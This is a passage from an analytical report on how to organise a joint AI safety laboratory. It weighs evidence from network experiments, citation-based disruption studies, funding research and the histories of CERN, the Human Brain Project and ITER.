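Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the task. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so a group that had gathered on a poor peak could still escape with one lucky move. In the remedy game, players had to find the earlier ingredients before they could reach the later ones. Much of AI safety research is probably closer to the remedy game. A group that has spent three years building interpretability tools can't quickly switch to a rival approach if it needs different tools and skills.

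But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, got both results on the same task. They simulated groups of 100 problem-solvers and changed only the rule for copying. When each problem-solver considered copying the most successful solution among three contacts, sparse networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. When each considered copying the most common solution among the three, well-connected networks did better, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. A new discovery spreads slowly if people copy only what is already common, so even a well-connected group keeps exploring for longer. Mason and Watts's players may have copied in this way, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared.

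If that is right, how researchers choose what to imitate matters as much as how many colleagues they hear from. Some separation between researchers would benefit a field in which everyone rushes after the latest leading result, but it is less necessary when people wait until several groups have adopted a method.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) point out in *Copy or collaborate?* that the simulated problem-solvers in earlier models could use a colleague's work only by copying it, whereas colleagues in a real laboratory also help one another solve problems. Akçakır et al. gave each of 16 simulated problem-solvers a skill that let it see only some of the possible next steps. To collaborate, a problem-solver asked its contacts what steps they would see from its position.

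When the problem-solvers only copied each other, a fully connected group did worse than one arranged in a line. On hard problems, its best solution was worse than the best that the same members found working alone. When they always collaborated, the fully connected group did better than the line. Some copying was useful, because without it most members never benefited from the best member's discovery. Akçakır and colleagues recommend that well-connected groups collaborate first and copy later. This supports putting researchers in close contact, as long as they use it to get help and not just to see which approach is ahead. However, the evidence comes from a simulation whose rules build in the benefit of asking for help.

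None of these experiments tested a centralised network, in which most contacts run through a few members. *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (2015) tested one in a simulation and reports "catastrophic performances" by large centralised groups on rugged problems. Its simulated problem-solvers learned from others only by imitating the best performer they could see, so the result may not apply to people who discuss their work.

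### Data scientists and AI agents

Students playing a game may also behave differently from people solving problems in their own field. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 people with training in statistics for eight trials. In each trial, two groups worked on the same problem of choosing variables for a statistical model. One problem was to predict a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which can be combined in 16,384 ways. Members of one group saw the group's top four solutions, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours.

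After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the well-connected groups than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse group was ahead on both its best and its average solution in all eight trials. Only sparse groups found the best possible solution, which they did in four trials. Members of both kinds of group tried new solutions equally often, but 64% of the people in the well-connected groups copied the leading solution in the first round, after which they all searched the same area.

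Brackbill and Centola made it hard to leave that area, because participants could change only one variable at a time and the software reversed any change that made the model worse. Participants saw one another's scores and solutions but could not discuss them. Real researchers can choose to put up with a setback, and their employers can protect them when they do. Brackbill and Centola themselves propose that organisations reward people for holding on to different and even inferior solutions. Failing that, they recommend fewer meetings and smaller working groups.

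He and colleagues also reran Mason and Watts's game, replacing the people in each group with 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b language model. Across 480 games, the copies chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of their 7,680 opening moves, so almost every group began by trying only one point. He and colleagues then added a sentence telling each copy to start at a random point, which raised the average score by 9.4 points per round, while the choice of network made a difference of less than three points. Once the copies started in different places, the better-connected groups scored slightly more, and He and colleagues saw no sign that sparse networks caught up on harder maps.

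The experiment covered one model and one short game, so other models may behave differently. But the searchers' failures were correlated because they all began with the same idea, and no arrangement of contacts could make up for that. Independent laboratories could run into the same problem if they hand parts of their research to copies of the same AI model.

### The disruption index

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, while a line of research can take decades. For evidence on real research, sociologists have turned to citations. The best-known result comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019), which covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The study used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017.

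The idea behind the index is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the work it was based on. To calculate it, one sorts later papers into those that cite only the new paper (F), those that cite both the new paper and something on its reference list (B), and those that cite something on the reference list but not the new paper (R). The index is

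(F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1, when all later papers that cite the new paper also cite its sources, to 1, when no later papers cite the sources. If six later papers cite only the new one, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

A 2017 version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports that papers by one author were as likely as those by five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but these papers were seldom highly disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Some of the difference arises because different people write different kinds of paper, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers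 by the same scientist and allowed for subject matter.

The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database contained only journal articles, so it missed much of their work. Since AI is one of those fields, the study is a poor guide to AI research.

### Does the small-team advantage survive?

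Critics have focused on reference lists. Suppose the new paper in the example above had cited 20 more background references. Three of the six later papers that seemed to cite it alone also cite one of the added references. Another 12 papers cite one of the added references but not the new paper.

| Reference list | Cite only the new paper (F) | Cite both (B) | Cite only its sources (R) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
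| Short | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Long | 3 | 5 | 14 | −0.09 |

Adding references can move a paper's score on the disruption index from disruptive to slightly the opposite, even though its contents and influence are unchanged. Large teams tend to write longer reference lists, which lowers their scores. Reference lists and teams have also both grown over the decades, which makes the two look connected even if they aren't.

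Petersen and colleagues (2025) allowed for the growth in citations and found that disruption rises slightly with team size. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, pointed out that Petersen and colleagues had also used a different database, counted citations over a shorter period, and left out papers with extreme numbers of citations or references, and that any of these choices might have produced the reversal. They therefore ran the analysis under a range of defensible choices. Larger teams were robustly less disruptive, but the effect was so small that Leibel and Bornmann doubted it had any practical relevance.

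Wu, the lead author of the original study, defends the finding with Lin and Li in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025). They report that it holds after allowing for reference lists, citation counts and historical period. They argue that counting citations for only five years, as Petersen and colleagues did, makes small teams look worse than they are, because their most important work can take a decade or more to be recognised.

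The latest analysis, Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), contradicts the earlier finding that larger teams are less disruptive. It covers 47 million papers. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until the reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption now increased with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, for 30 years or without limit, so a short citation window cannot explain the reversal. They also devised an index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. On this index, single-author papers average 0.19 and papers with ten or more authors average 0.25.

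Huang and Xie tested the new index on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning papers. It ranked a recognised paper above an ordinary one between 94% and 98% of the time, depending on the list. The old index did so between 26% and 79% of the time, and on two lists it fell below the 50% expected by chance.

That seriously undermines the old index, but the new one can also give a paper a high score largely because it is popular. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a new paper, 100 of those also cite an older paper it builds on, and no other papers cite the older one. The new paper scores (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.8. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both attract many citations, so some of what Huang and Xie measured may be popularity. They warn that large teams may differ from small ones in topic and resources, so their result does not show that adding people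 to a team makes its work more disruptive.

Seven years after the *Nature* article, researchers still disagree about whether the effect favours small or large teams, and the estimates that favour small teams may be too small to matter, so neither side in the debate over a joint laboratory should rely on this evidence.

Even an undisputed result would be weak evidence about centralisation, because team size only counts the names on a paper. A two-person paper may come from an institute whose director chose the topic, while a 200-person paper may come from 40 independent universities. Important work can also get a low score on the index. In 1995 a team including Wolfgang Ketterle reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier, and Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize for it. Later papers nearly always cite the 1995 paper together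 with its predecessors, so the original index classes it as developing old ideas. A paper showing experimentally that a proposed AI safety method works would probably get a similar score, though it might be the most valuable paper of the decade.

The effect of team size is also hard to separate from the effect of the problem being studied. Some problems need large teams because they need large machines. If those problems involve testing existing theories, large teams will look less disruptive even though no small team could have done the work. Comparing the same scientist's work in large and small teams does not remove this difficulty, because a scientist may join a large team for one sort of problem and work alone on another.

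### Checking claims from centralised communities

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans's *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019) came closer to measuring centralisation. They collected 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes, such as that a certain chemical makes a certain gene less active. They checked these against results from a large programme of automated experiments that had measured the effects of many drugs on many genes in a standard way.

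Claims published in a single paper agreed with the automated experiments 19% more often than chance, compared with 45.5% for claims published in several papers. However, among the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those from centralised communities were less likely to agree with the experiments. Danchev and colleagues call a community centralised when the same authors appear on many of its papers and use similar methods. Claims were more likely to agree with the experiments when more independent teams had tested them with a wider range of methods.

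This is the most relevant of the publication studies because it measures whether findings were right, not how often people cited them. Its finding also fits the arithmetic of correlated failure. But the study is observational and covers only one type of claim in biology. The automated experiments also make errors, and communities may centralise around harder questions. "Centralised" here refers to people and methods. Nothing in the study suggests that sharing a building or a computer would make results less reliable, unless it also led researchers to use the same methods.

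### Many small grants or a few large ones

A joint laboratory would also concentrate money. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviews the arguments and evidence on whether funders get more from a few large grants or many small ones. The researchers screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely. In a substantial share of the empirical studies, output stopped rising as grants grew, or rose more slowly than funding.

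In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Fortin and Currie compared the grants and publications of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, so impact per dollar was lower for those with large grants. Those who also had a grant from the national health research agency were no more productive than those who didn't.

Fortin and Currie measured impact by papers and citations, which have the drawbacks already described. Studies of this kind also deal mostly with grants to individual researchers or groups who already have salaries, offices and some equipment, so a bigger grant may pay for another assistant who adds less than the first did. But returns diminish only once a group has enough to work with, and some research on frontier models may need far more than an ordinary grant provides.

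Evans, who worked on both the *Nature* study and the one on drugs and genes, thinks funders should behave more like venture capitalists than big banks. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he recommends backing "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and accepting that most will fail. His advice to keep efforts disconnected is better supported, by the evidence on replication, than his advice to keep them small, which relies on disputed evidence about team size.

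However, splitting the money among small teams may not be enough to produce disruptive research. In the 2017 version of their study, Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies. By the original index, small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write what they expect reviewers to like, or teams may feel bound to a plan once it is funded. The index is unreliable, so this is weak evidence, but the explanations are plausible. If they are right, a joint fund could pay 50 small groups in 20 countries and still get similar, cautious projects.

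## How does CERN divide work between one site and many institutes?

CERN owns a chain of particle accelerators on the border between France and Switzerland, but it employs few of the physicists who use them. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff and 12,639 outside users, almost five users for every member of staff. The users work for universities and national laboratories, which pay their salaries. Some move to Geneva for years, while others visit for a few weeks and do the rest of their work at home. Most of CERN's staff are engineers, technicians and administrators who build and run the machines.

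CERN's largest machine is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which two beams of protons collide. Four big detectors record the collisions. The smaller accelerators that feed the LHC also supply beams to many smaller experiments. CERN reports that in 2025, 50 experiments used ISOLDE, which makes beams of radioactive atoms, and 30 used a neutron source called n_TOF. Experiments outside the LHC produced 157 papers that year, compared with 253 from the four big detectors. One site can evidently host a varied programme if its equipment serves more than one purpose.

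Of the five things a joint AI laboratory might centralise, CERN fully centralises only the hardware, and only the accelerators. Member states pay for these through a common budget of almost 1.5 billion Swiss francs a year, while national agencies pay for most of the detectors and for the users' salaries. Control of the agenda is also divided. Physicists propose their own experiments, but committees at CERN choose among them, and the member states together decide which large accelerator to build next.

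### Votes and money

CERN has 25 member states. Each sends two delegates to the governing Council, one from its government and one representing its scientists, and has a single vote however much it pays. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, most decisions need only a simple majority, although the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. The Council appoints eminent scientists, without regard to nationality, to a Scientific Policy Committee that judges the merit of proposed work.

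The countries that pay most have more influence than the Council's voting rule alone would give them. The 2025 annual report went to the Finance Committee before the Council, and a recommendation there needed a majority of states and the support of states paying at least 51% of all contributions. Germany alone pays 21% of the budget (Womersley, 2024, *Cern can’t brush off German objections to flagship project*).

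Governments can also influence an experiment from outside CERN, because they fund their own physicists' share of each detector. LHCb, one of the four big detectors, is planning a major upgrade. CERN's reviewers have assessed the science, and the LHCb team has turned to a reduced version of the plan while it talks to funding agencies. In November 2026 the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined other scientists in condemning a British decision to withdraw support for the upgrade, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026). No single funder controls the agenda, but any large one can leave an experiment that others also rely on short of money by withdrawing.

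### ATLAS from proposal to publication

In 1992 physicists had four rival designs for a general-purpose detector at the planned LHC. The teams behind two of them merged to form ATLAS, and that October they sent a letter of intent to the LHC Committee, a panel of physicists that reviews experiments for CERN. The committee compared the three remaining proposals and in 1993 let two go forward, ATLAS and CMS.

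ATLAS then wrote a full technical proposal and, later, detailed designs for each part, and the committee reviewed them all. Funding agencies signed an agreement setting out who would build and pay for what. Institutes in Japan, Israel and China, for example, made chambers to detect muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The parts went to Geneva, where teams assembled them in a cavern about 100 metres underground. The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009, 17 years after the letter of intent.

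An ATLAS member with an idea joins a working group, and a small team, often from several universities, does the analysis. CERN does not tell them what to look for in the data. ATLAS appoints reviewers from among its other members and circulates the draft to everyone in the collaboration before sending the paper to a journal under the names of roughly 3,000 people. ATLAS submitted 74 papers in 2025, when 1,200 PhD students were working on the experiment. The studies of team size would count each of those papers as the work of one very large team, even if a dozen people did the analysis.

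Newer experiments go through similar steps. SHiP, a search for particles that hardly interact with ordinary matter, began as a proposal in 2013. It now involves 42 institutes from 18 countries and should start recording data in 2032. It won its underground hall over other proposals, including one to study rare particle decays. The institutes had chosen their own questions, but a committee at CERN had to decide which came first because they all needed the same hall.

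### Two detectors on one collider

ATLAS and CMS look for the same things with different equipment. CMS bends the paths of charged particles with one very strong magnet and uses crystals to measure the energy of electrons and photons. ATLAS has a weaker central magnet and huge coils around the outside, and it measures the same energies with liquid argon.

The LHC has both ATLAS and CMS because nobody outside CERN can repeat an LHC experiment. A fault in one detector or its software might look like a discovery, but a second experiment with different hardware and software is unlikely to have the same fault.

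The most important test of this arrangement was the search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in 1964. It decays almost at once, so both teams looked for a surplus of its decay products at one energy. The teams kept their results from each other during the analysis. CMS also fixed its rules for selecting collisions before it looked at the part of the new data where the signal might be. The teams presented their results on 4 July 2012. In the papers that followed, ATLAS put the particle's mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS put it at 125.3 GeV, which agree within the margins of error. Chance alone would produce a signal as strong as the one in CMS about once in 3.5 million tries, and the signal in ATLAS was stronger. CERN credits the discovery to both experiments.

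The ATLAS and CMS detectors each cost roughly 500 million Swiss francs in materials alone, and each needs its own large staff. In 2025, 1,225 PhD students worked on CMS, and about as many worked on ATLAS. But a second collider would have cost billions. CERN duplicated the detector but shared the more expensive collider, which is roughly the approach supported by Nelson's analysis of aircraft prototypes.

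Two detectors can still give the same wrong result because they share beams and many theoretical calculations and simulation programs. Chance fluctuations can also produce similar false signals in both at the same time. Late in 2015 both teams reported faint signs of an unexpected particle at about 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before new data in 2016 showed that the signs were chance fluctuations.

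A joint AI laboratory could copy this arrangement by having two teams examine the same model on the same computers. The teams would use different methods and would not see each other's results until both had finished. The laboratory would need enough computing power for both teams, but not a second data centre.

### The computing grid

The LHC's computing is even more dispersed than the construction of its detectors. CERN could not afford all the computers that the LHC would need. Many of the countries taking part already had computing centres and preferred to spend their money at home. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid joins these centres into one system, so a physicist can submit a job without knowing where it will run. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, gives the number of centres as 170, in 36 countries, a figure that comes from a book published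 in 2021. The grid has three main tiers:

- Tier 0 is mainly CERN's own data centre, which stores the original data, does the first processing and sends copies out.
- Tier 1 is a group of a dozen or so large national centres, which hold a second copy of the data between them and reprocess it as methods improve.
- Tier 2 is made up of universities and other institutes, which simulate collisions and run the physicists' analyses.

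In 2025 the detectors recorded 252 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the grid ran about 1.5 million jobs a day. Data moved between sites at an average of more than 70 gigabytes a second. Spare capacity added about 30% to the computing power the centres had pledged. Several centres hold copies of the data, so a fire or power cut at one of them would not destroy it.

The grid is good evidence that institutions in dozens of countries can run one computing system while each owns its machines. But particle physics is unusually easy to divide. Each recorded collision is a separate event, so different computers can analyse different collisions without exchanging anything. The chips that train a large AI model have to exchange results constantly, so companies usually put them close together with very fast connections. Tests on existing models and experiments on small ones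 are easier to spread across sites.

### The dispute over the next collider

Thousands of physicists can choose what to look for in the LHC's data, but they must all use the same collider. The LHC is due to run until 2041, more than 30 years after its first collisions. Its proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), would need a tunnel 91 kilometres around and would occupy the field for even longer. The first machine, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles from about 2045, mainly to study the Higgs boson in detail. A much more powerful proton collider could replace it in about 2070.

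On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names the FCC-ee collider as the preferred next project. The Council has not yet approved the project or found the money for it. According to CERN's *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026), the strategy is not a funding decision, and the aim is to decide on the collider by 2028. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) puts the estimated cost at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion, which is several billion more than CERN can pay from its budget. Private donors have pledged $1 billion, but in late October negotiations over the rest were still likely to be difficult, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026).

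Many physicists have argued that CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would crowd out other ideas. A *Nature* reporter interviewed more than two dozen researchers for an early 2025 article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Who Will Build the Next Giant Particle Collider?* Some wanted a linear collider, which they expected to be cheaper and ready sooner. Others wanted CERN to put more money into unproven technologies, such as colliding muons, that might reach high energies before 2070. Jochen Schieck, a member of the CERN Council, said he would find it "very unfair to impose a physics programme on my grandchildren".

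Some of the researchers had felt pressure to support the FCC in public, because funders might not pay for a project that physicists were arguing about. Tatsuya Nakada, who had led an earlier strategy review, said that presenting a united front made sense after a decision but could suppress other opinions before one. Halina Abramowicz, who led the 2020 review, thought many colleagues supported the FCC because it could keep the LHC's community of about 15,000 people at work. If she was right, the LHC's size became a reason to choose another project just as large, whatever its scientific merits. A joint AI laboratory with thousands of staff could also come to choose large projects because they would keep its staff employed.

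The FCC's supporters reply that nobody can afford every collider, so physicists have to agree on one at some point. CERN says it has spent almost three times as much on linear-collider studies as on the FCC, whose feasibility study cost 113 million Swiss francs. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) notes that the 2026 strategy drew on more than 260 written submissions. The Council's president, Costas Fountas, wrote in CERN Courier that physicists argued for their ideas openly and then reached "an overwhelming consensus".

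The strategy group also found the alternatives less attractive than their advocates did. Jenny List, a physicist at the German laboratory DESY, had told *Nature* that a linear collider could cost less than half as much as the FCC-ee. The group estimated that one linear design reaching 550 GeV would cost about as much as the FCC-ee and another about 60% as much, and it judged that both would support less physics research. The FCC would also allow a wider variety of experiments, because it could serve four detectors at once, whereas a linear collider can run only one experiment at a time.

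The consensus counts in the FCC's favour, but the Council's unanimous vote did not commit any government to pay. Germany's research ministry had said in 2024 that the FCC "has to be considered as not affordable". The historian of physics Michael Riordan wants CERN to prepare another plan in case the FCC is not funded (Riordan (2026), in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*). The official fallback is a reduced FCC-ee, which would save only about 15%, because more than a third of the cost is digging the tunnel. The strategy group did not rank the other options.

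There may also be no rival project elsewhere. China left its own similar collider out of its 2026–30 plan, and its physicists hope to join the FCC instead, though they will try again at home if CERN has not approved the FCC-ee by 2029. In the early 1990s, by contrast, the United States was building the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas while CERN was planning the LHC. Congress cancelled the American machine in 1993 after spending $2 billion. Florencia Canelli, the Swiss scientific delegate to the CERN Council, concludes that governments have to see such projects through (Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The cancellation also shows why a second organisation with its own plan is useful. The LHC was already technically mature by then, and physicists later used it to find the Higgs boson. But building it took resources from CERN's other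 work. Canelli says CERN cut about 800 permanent jobs during construction to help pay for it.

### From proposal to first accelerator

CERN took almost five years to set up and another three to start its first accelerator. The early dates below come from Seifert's essay on its origins.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1949 | The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposes a multinational laboratory |
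| June 1950 | The American physicist Isidor Rabi asks UNESCO to support regional laboratories |
| February 1952 | Eleven countries sign a provisional agreement |
| July 1953 | The founding treaty is ready for signature |
| September 1954 | Enough countries have ratified the treaty for CERN to exist |
| August 1957 | The first accelerator, the Synchrocyclotron, starts up |
| November 1959 | The Proton Synchrotron starts up and is briefly the world's most powerful accelerator |

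On the same timetable, a laboratory proposed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would switch on its first machine in mid-2030. An AI laboratory could probably buy its equipment faster than CERN built its accelerators. Chatham House points out that AI chips and servers are modular, so a new institute could expand much more quickly than earlier large science projects. The treaty, however, might take as long as CERN's, or longer. Seifert, relying partly on inference, argues that the United States helped CERN because it wanted to stabilise Western Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A joint AI laboratory could not count on a sponsor with such strong reasons to help.

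### Where the comparison with AI fails

A joint AI safety laboratory would have less reason than CERN to put all its hardware on one site or commit to one design for decades. An LHC experiment needs the whole collider, but an AI safety group can do useful work with 1,000 chips and buy another 1,000 from a commercial supplier the following year. The main exception is training a model as large as the AI companies' best. The laboratory would also have to keep buying chips, because they become outdated within a few years, whereas CERN has used the LHC since 2009.

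Ownership also differs between particle physics and AI. CERN owns the LHC, and the institutes that use it helped to build the detectors, so physicists know their instruments in detail. CERN isn't behind anyone, because nobody has a better collider, but private companies own the leading AI models. Chatham House warns that a public laboratory would learn about the companies' discoveries late, even if they eventually published everything, and that good researchers might not want to work somewhere that was always behind.

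Particle physicists also share an accepted theory of particles and forces, the Standard Model. It predicted how the Higgs boson would decay, and physicists agreed on how strong the evidence for the particle had to be. They could put most of their money into one machine because they largely agreed on what it was for. The theory does not predict whether the FCC's proton collider, planned for 2070, would find anything new, which is one reason the FCC has divided them. AI safety researchers have even less to guide them, because they have no accepted theory of why a model behaves as it does and disagree about what evidence would show that it is safe. If they had to choose one large project today, they would have much less information than the physicists who planned the LHC.

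Frazier, a legal scholar, thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work for political reasons. CERN's founders were a small group of European countries with similar aims. Their treaty confined CERN to pure research and excluded military work. Several of them later mothballed their own particle physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do this for AI, which they consider vital to their economies and armed forces. Governments have not agreed on what a joint laboratory would do. It might only test models that companies submit, or it might also develop ways of making them safer. Frazier expects that each addition to its mission could make some members less willing to take part.

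These objections are strongest against a plan that requires governments to give up their national programmes. A shared computer and a modest common fund would require much less of them. Frazier's other argument, that CERN's model suits AI badly because AI research is spread over many places, is less convincing. Frazier's own description of CERN's users shows that most of its researchers are spread over many places too.

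Frazier prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts meet at intervals to assess the research and report to governments. Governments could agree on such a panel more easily, and it would cost far less. But it would mostly review other people's work, so safety researchers would still need computers and access to the companies' models.

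## What happened when other large projects centralised or divided the work?

CERN's physicists share an accepted theory and all need the same machine, so CERN may be a poor guide to fields where neither is true. Four other large projects centralised different things. The Human Brain Project gave three people control of the money and the research plan, while its scientists worked in more than a hundred institutions. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, has one design and one site, but its parts come from factories around the world. The Human Genome Project divided a single job among many laboratories. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, paid for several competing methods under one command.

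### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 as a ten-year European programme with a promised budget of €1 billion. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that researchers could simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer within ten years.

The project's leaders promoted it by comparing it to CERN. In *The Human Brain Project*, a lecture at CERN subtitled "following CERN's example", Markram argued that fragmented knowledge was the main reason scientists did not understand the brain, and he proposed uniting the fragments in one computer model. His co-director Richard Frackowiak called the project "a CERN for the brain". In Vivo's *The digital reproduction of the brain has begun* reports that another co-director, Karlheinz Meier, likened it to CERN's accelerator.

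The neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014) rejected the comparison between the Human Brain Project and CERN in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* They wrote that CERN is a cooperative built around shared instruments, which physicists use to collect data and test carefully constructed hypotheses. The Human Brain Project had no such hypotheses for its simulations to test, and it lacked basic data, including a detailed map of the connections between neurons.

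The project was also run very differently from CERN. Its 112 institutions were spread across Europe, but most of the power was held by an executive committee of three people, two of whom worked at the same Swiss university. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, independent mediators later found that these three controlled the board that distributed the money, and that Markram and other board members had received funds through their own decisions. Markram also sat on every advisory board meant to scrutinise his work.

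In spring 2014 the Human Brain Project's leaders planned a second phase without its cognitive neuroscience programme, which studied how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception. This would have removed 18 laboratories from the project. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter (Bio-IT World, *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists*, 2014). More than 800 people eventually signed it.

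The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) said that many laboratories had refused to join at the start because the approach was too narrow, and that departures had since made it narrower. It called for an independent review and, if the Commission would not reform the project, for the money to go to individual investigators through ordinary grants. The signatories also pledged not to apply for the project's "partnering" schemes. This was a serious threat because the project's leaders were counting on partners, funded mostly by national governments, for about half the budget.

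The project's board agreed to mediation that autumn. A committee of 27 scientists reported in March 2015, and all but two of them sided with the critics on almost every point. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) says the committee criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) lists the committee's scientific recommendations, which were to set concrete goals achievable in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and reserve part of the budget for open competitions that outsiders could enter.

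The project adopted most of this. A 22-member board replaced the three-member committee, according to Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*. Every group, including Markram's, had to reapply for funding every two years. The project published 370 papers and other works in its first 30 months and 704 in the next 24, according to its own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. Some increase was likely anyway, because new projects take time to produce results.

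When the project ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a human brain. It had produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. It also left EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share brain data, software and access to supercomputers. The Commission granted EBRAINS another €38 million in January 2024. Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel that the Commission appointed, judge that the project transformed several fields. Frégnac, a member of the project, was less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he said in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

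The revolt was clearly due to the project's structure, which let three people remove a whole discipline without the consent of the scientists in it. The structure may also have cost the project money. It received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. The EU's share was close to the €430 million that Frégnac and Laurent had expected the Commission to spend on the core project, so most of the shortfall was in the partners' contributions. The boycott and the bad publicity probably made partners more reluctant to contribute, although some governments might have held back anyway.

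The project's failure to simulate a brain is harder to blame on its structure, since many neuroscientists thought the goal impossible in ten years under any management. Its first leaders had imposed a plan that much of the field rejected. After the project dispersed power, their successors never found a plan that unified the work, and critics complained that it was fragmented. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said that the project never had a list of reasonable questions to address.

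### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor that will attempt fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Magnets will confine an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. The reactor will not generate electricity. ITER's seven members (China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the founding agreement in 2006 and govern the project through a council, which must approve the design, schedule and budget.

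The members pay partly in kind by hiring their own companies to make agreed components, which they then deliver to the site. In 2024 they contributed €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). Governments like the arrangement because it lets them spend the money at home and gives their industries experience with fusion technology. But the ITER Organization has to fit together components from firms it did not choose, and it cannot easily move an order to another firm.

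ITER has had long delays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, the original plan was to begin experiments in 2020 at a total cost of $10 billion. In 2016 ITER moved full operation to 2035 and added $5.2 billion to the cost, and in 2024 it moved the date to 2039 and added about the same amount again. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that research will begin in 2034 with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The plasma should reach its full electric current in 2036, and in 2039 ITER will switch to the mixture of deuterium and tritium that a power plant would use.

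Nobody can say exactly what the ITER reactor will cost. The American figures imply a total of about $20 billion, but EU auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). The two totals must count different things. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, declined to give an overall figure in 2024 because in-kind funding made it too complex. This difficulty results directly from ITER's structure, in which each member buys its share from its own suppliers in its own currency.

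In-kind supply could have contributed to the delay, but it is less certain how much. Parts from different countries have to match closely, and a fault may not be found until a component reaches France. Work on the neighbouring parts then has to wait while the organisation, the member and the member's contractor settle who will repair the fault and who will pay.

Something similar happened with the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma. South Korea made four of its nine sectors and Europe made five. A presentation by Becoulet, a senior ITER official, lists five sectors that needed repair, four already at the site and one still with its European supplier. Engineers also had to replace corroded cooling pipes on the shield that protects the magnets from heat.

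These faults do not prove that a single buyer would have done better. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, and poor quality in design, manufacturing and "project culture". *The implications of the new ITER schedule* (Günter, 2024) reports that Barabaschi also cited over-optimistic planning. A company that owned the whole project could have had all of these problems. Shared supply probably made them slower to fix, but the evidence does not show by how many years.

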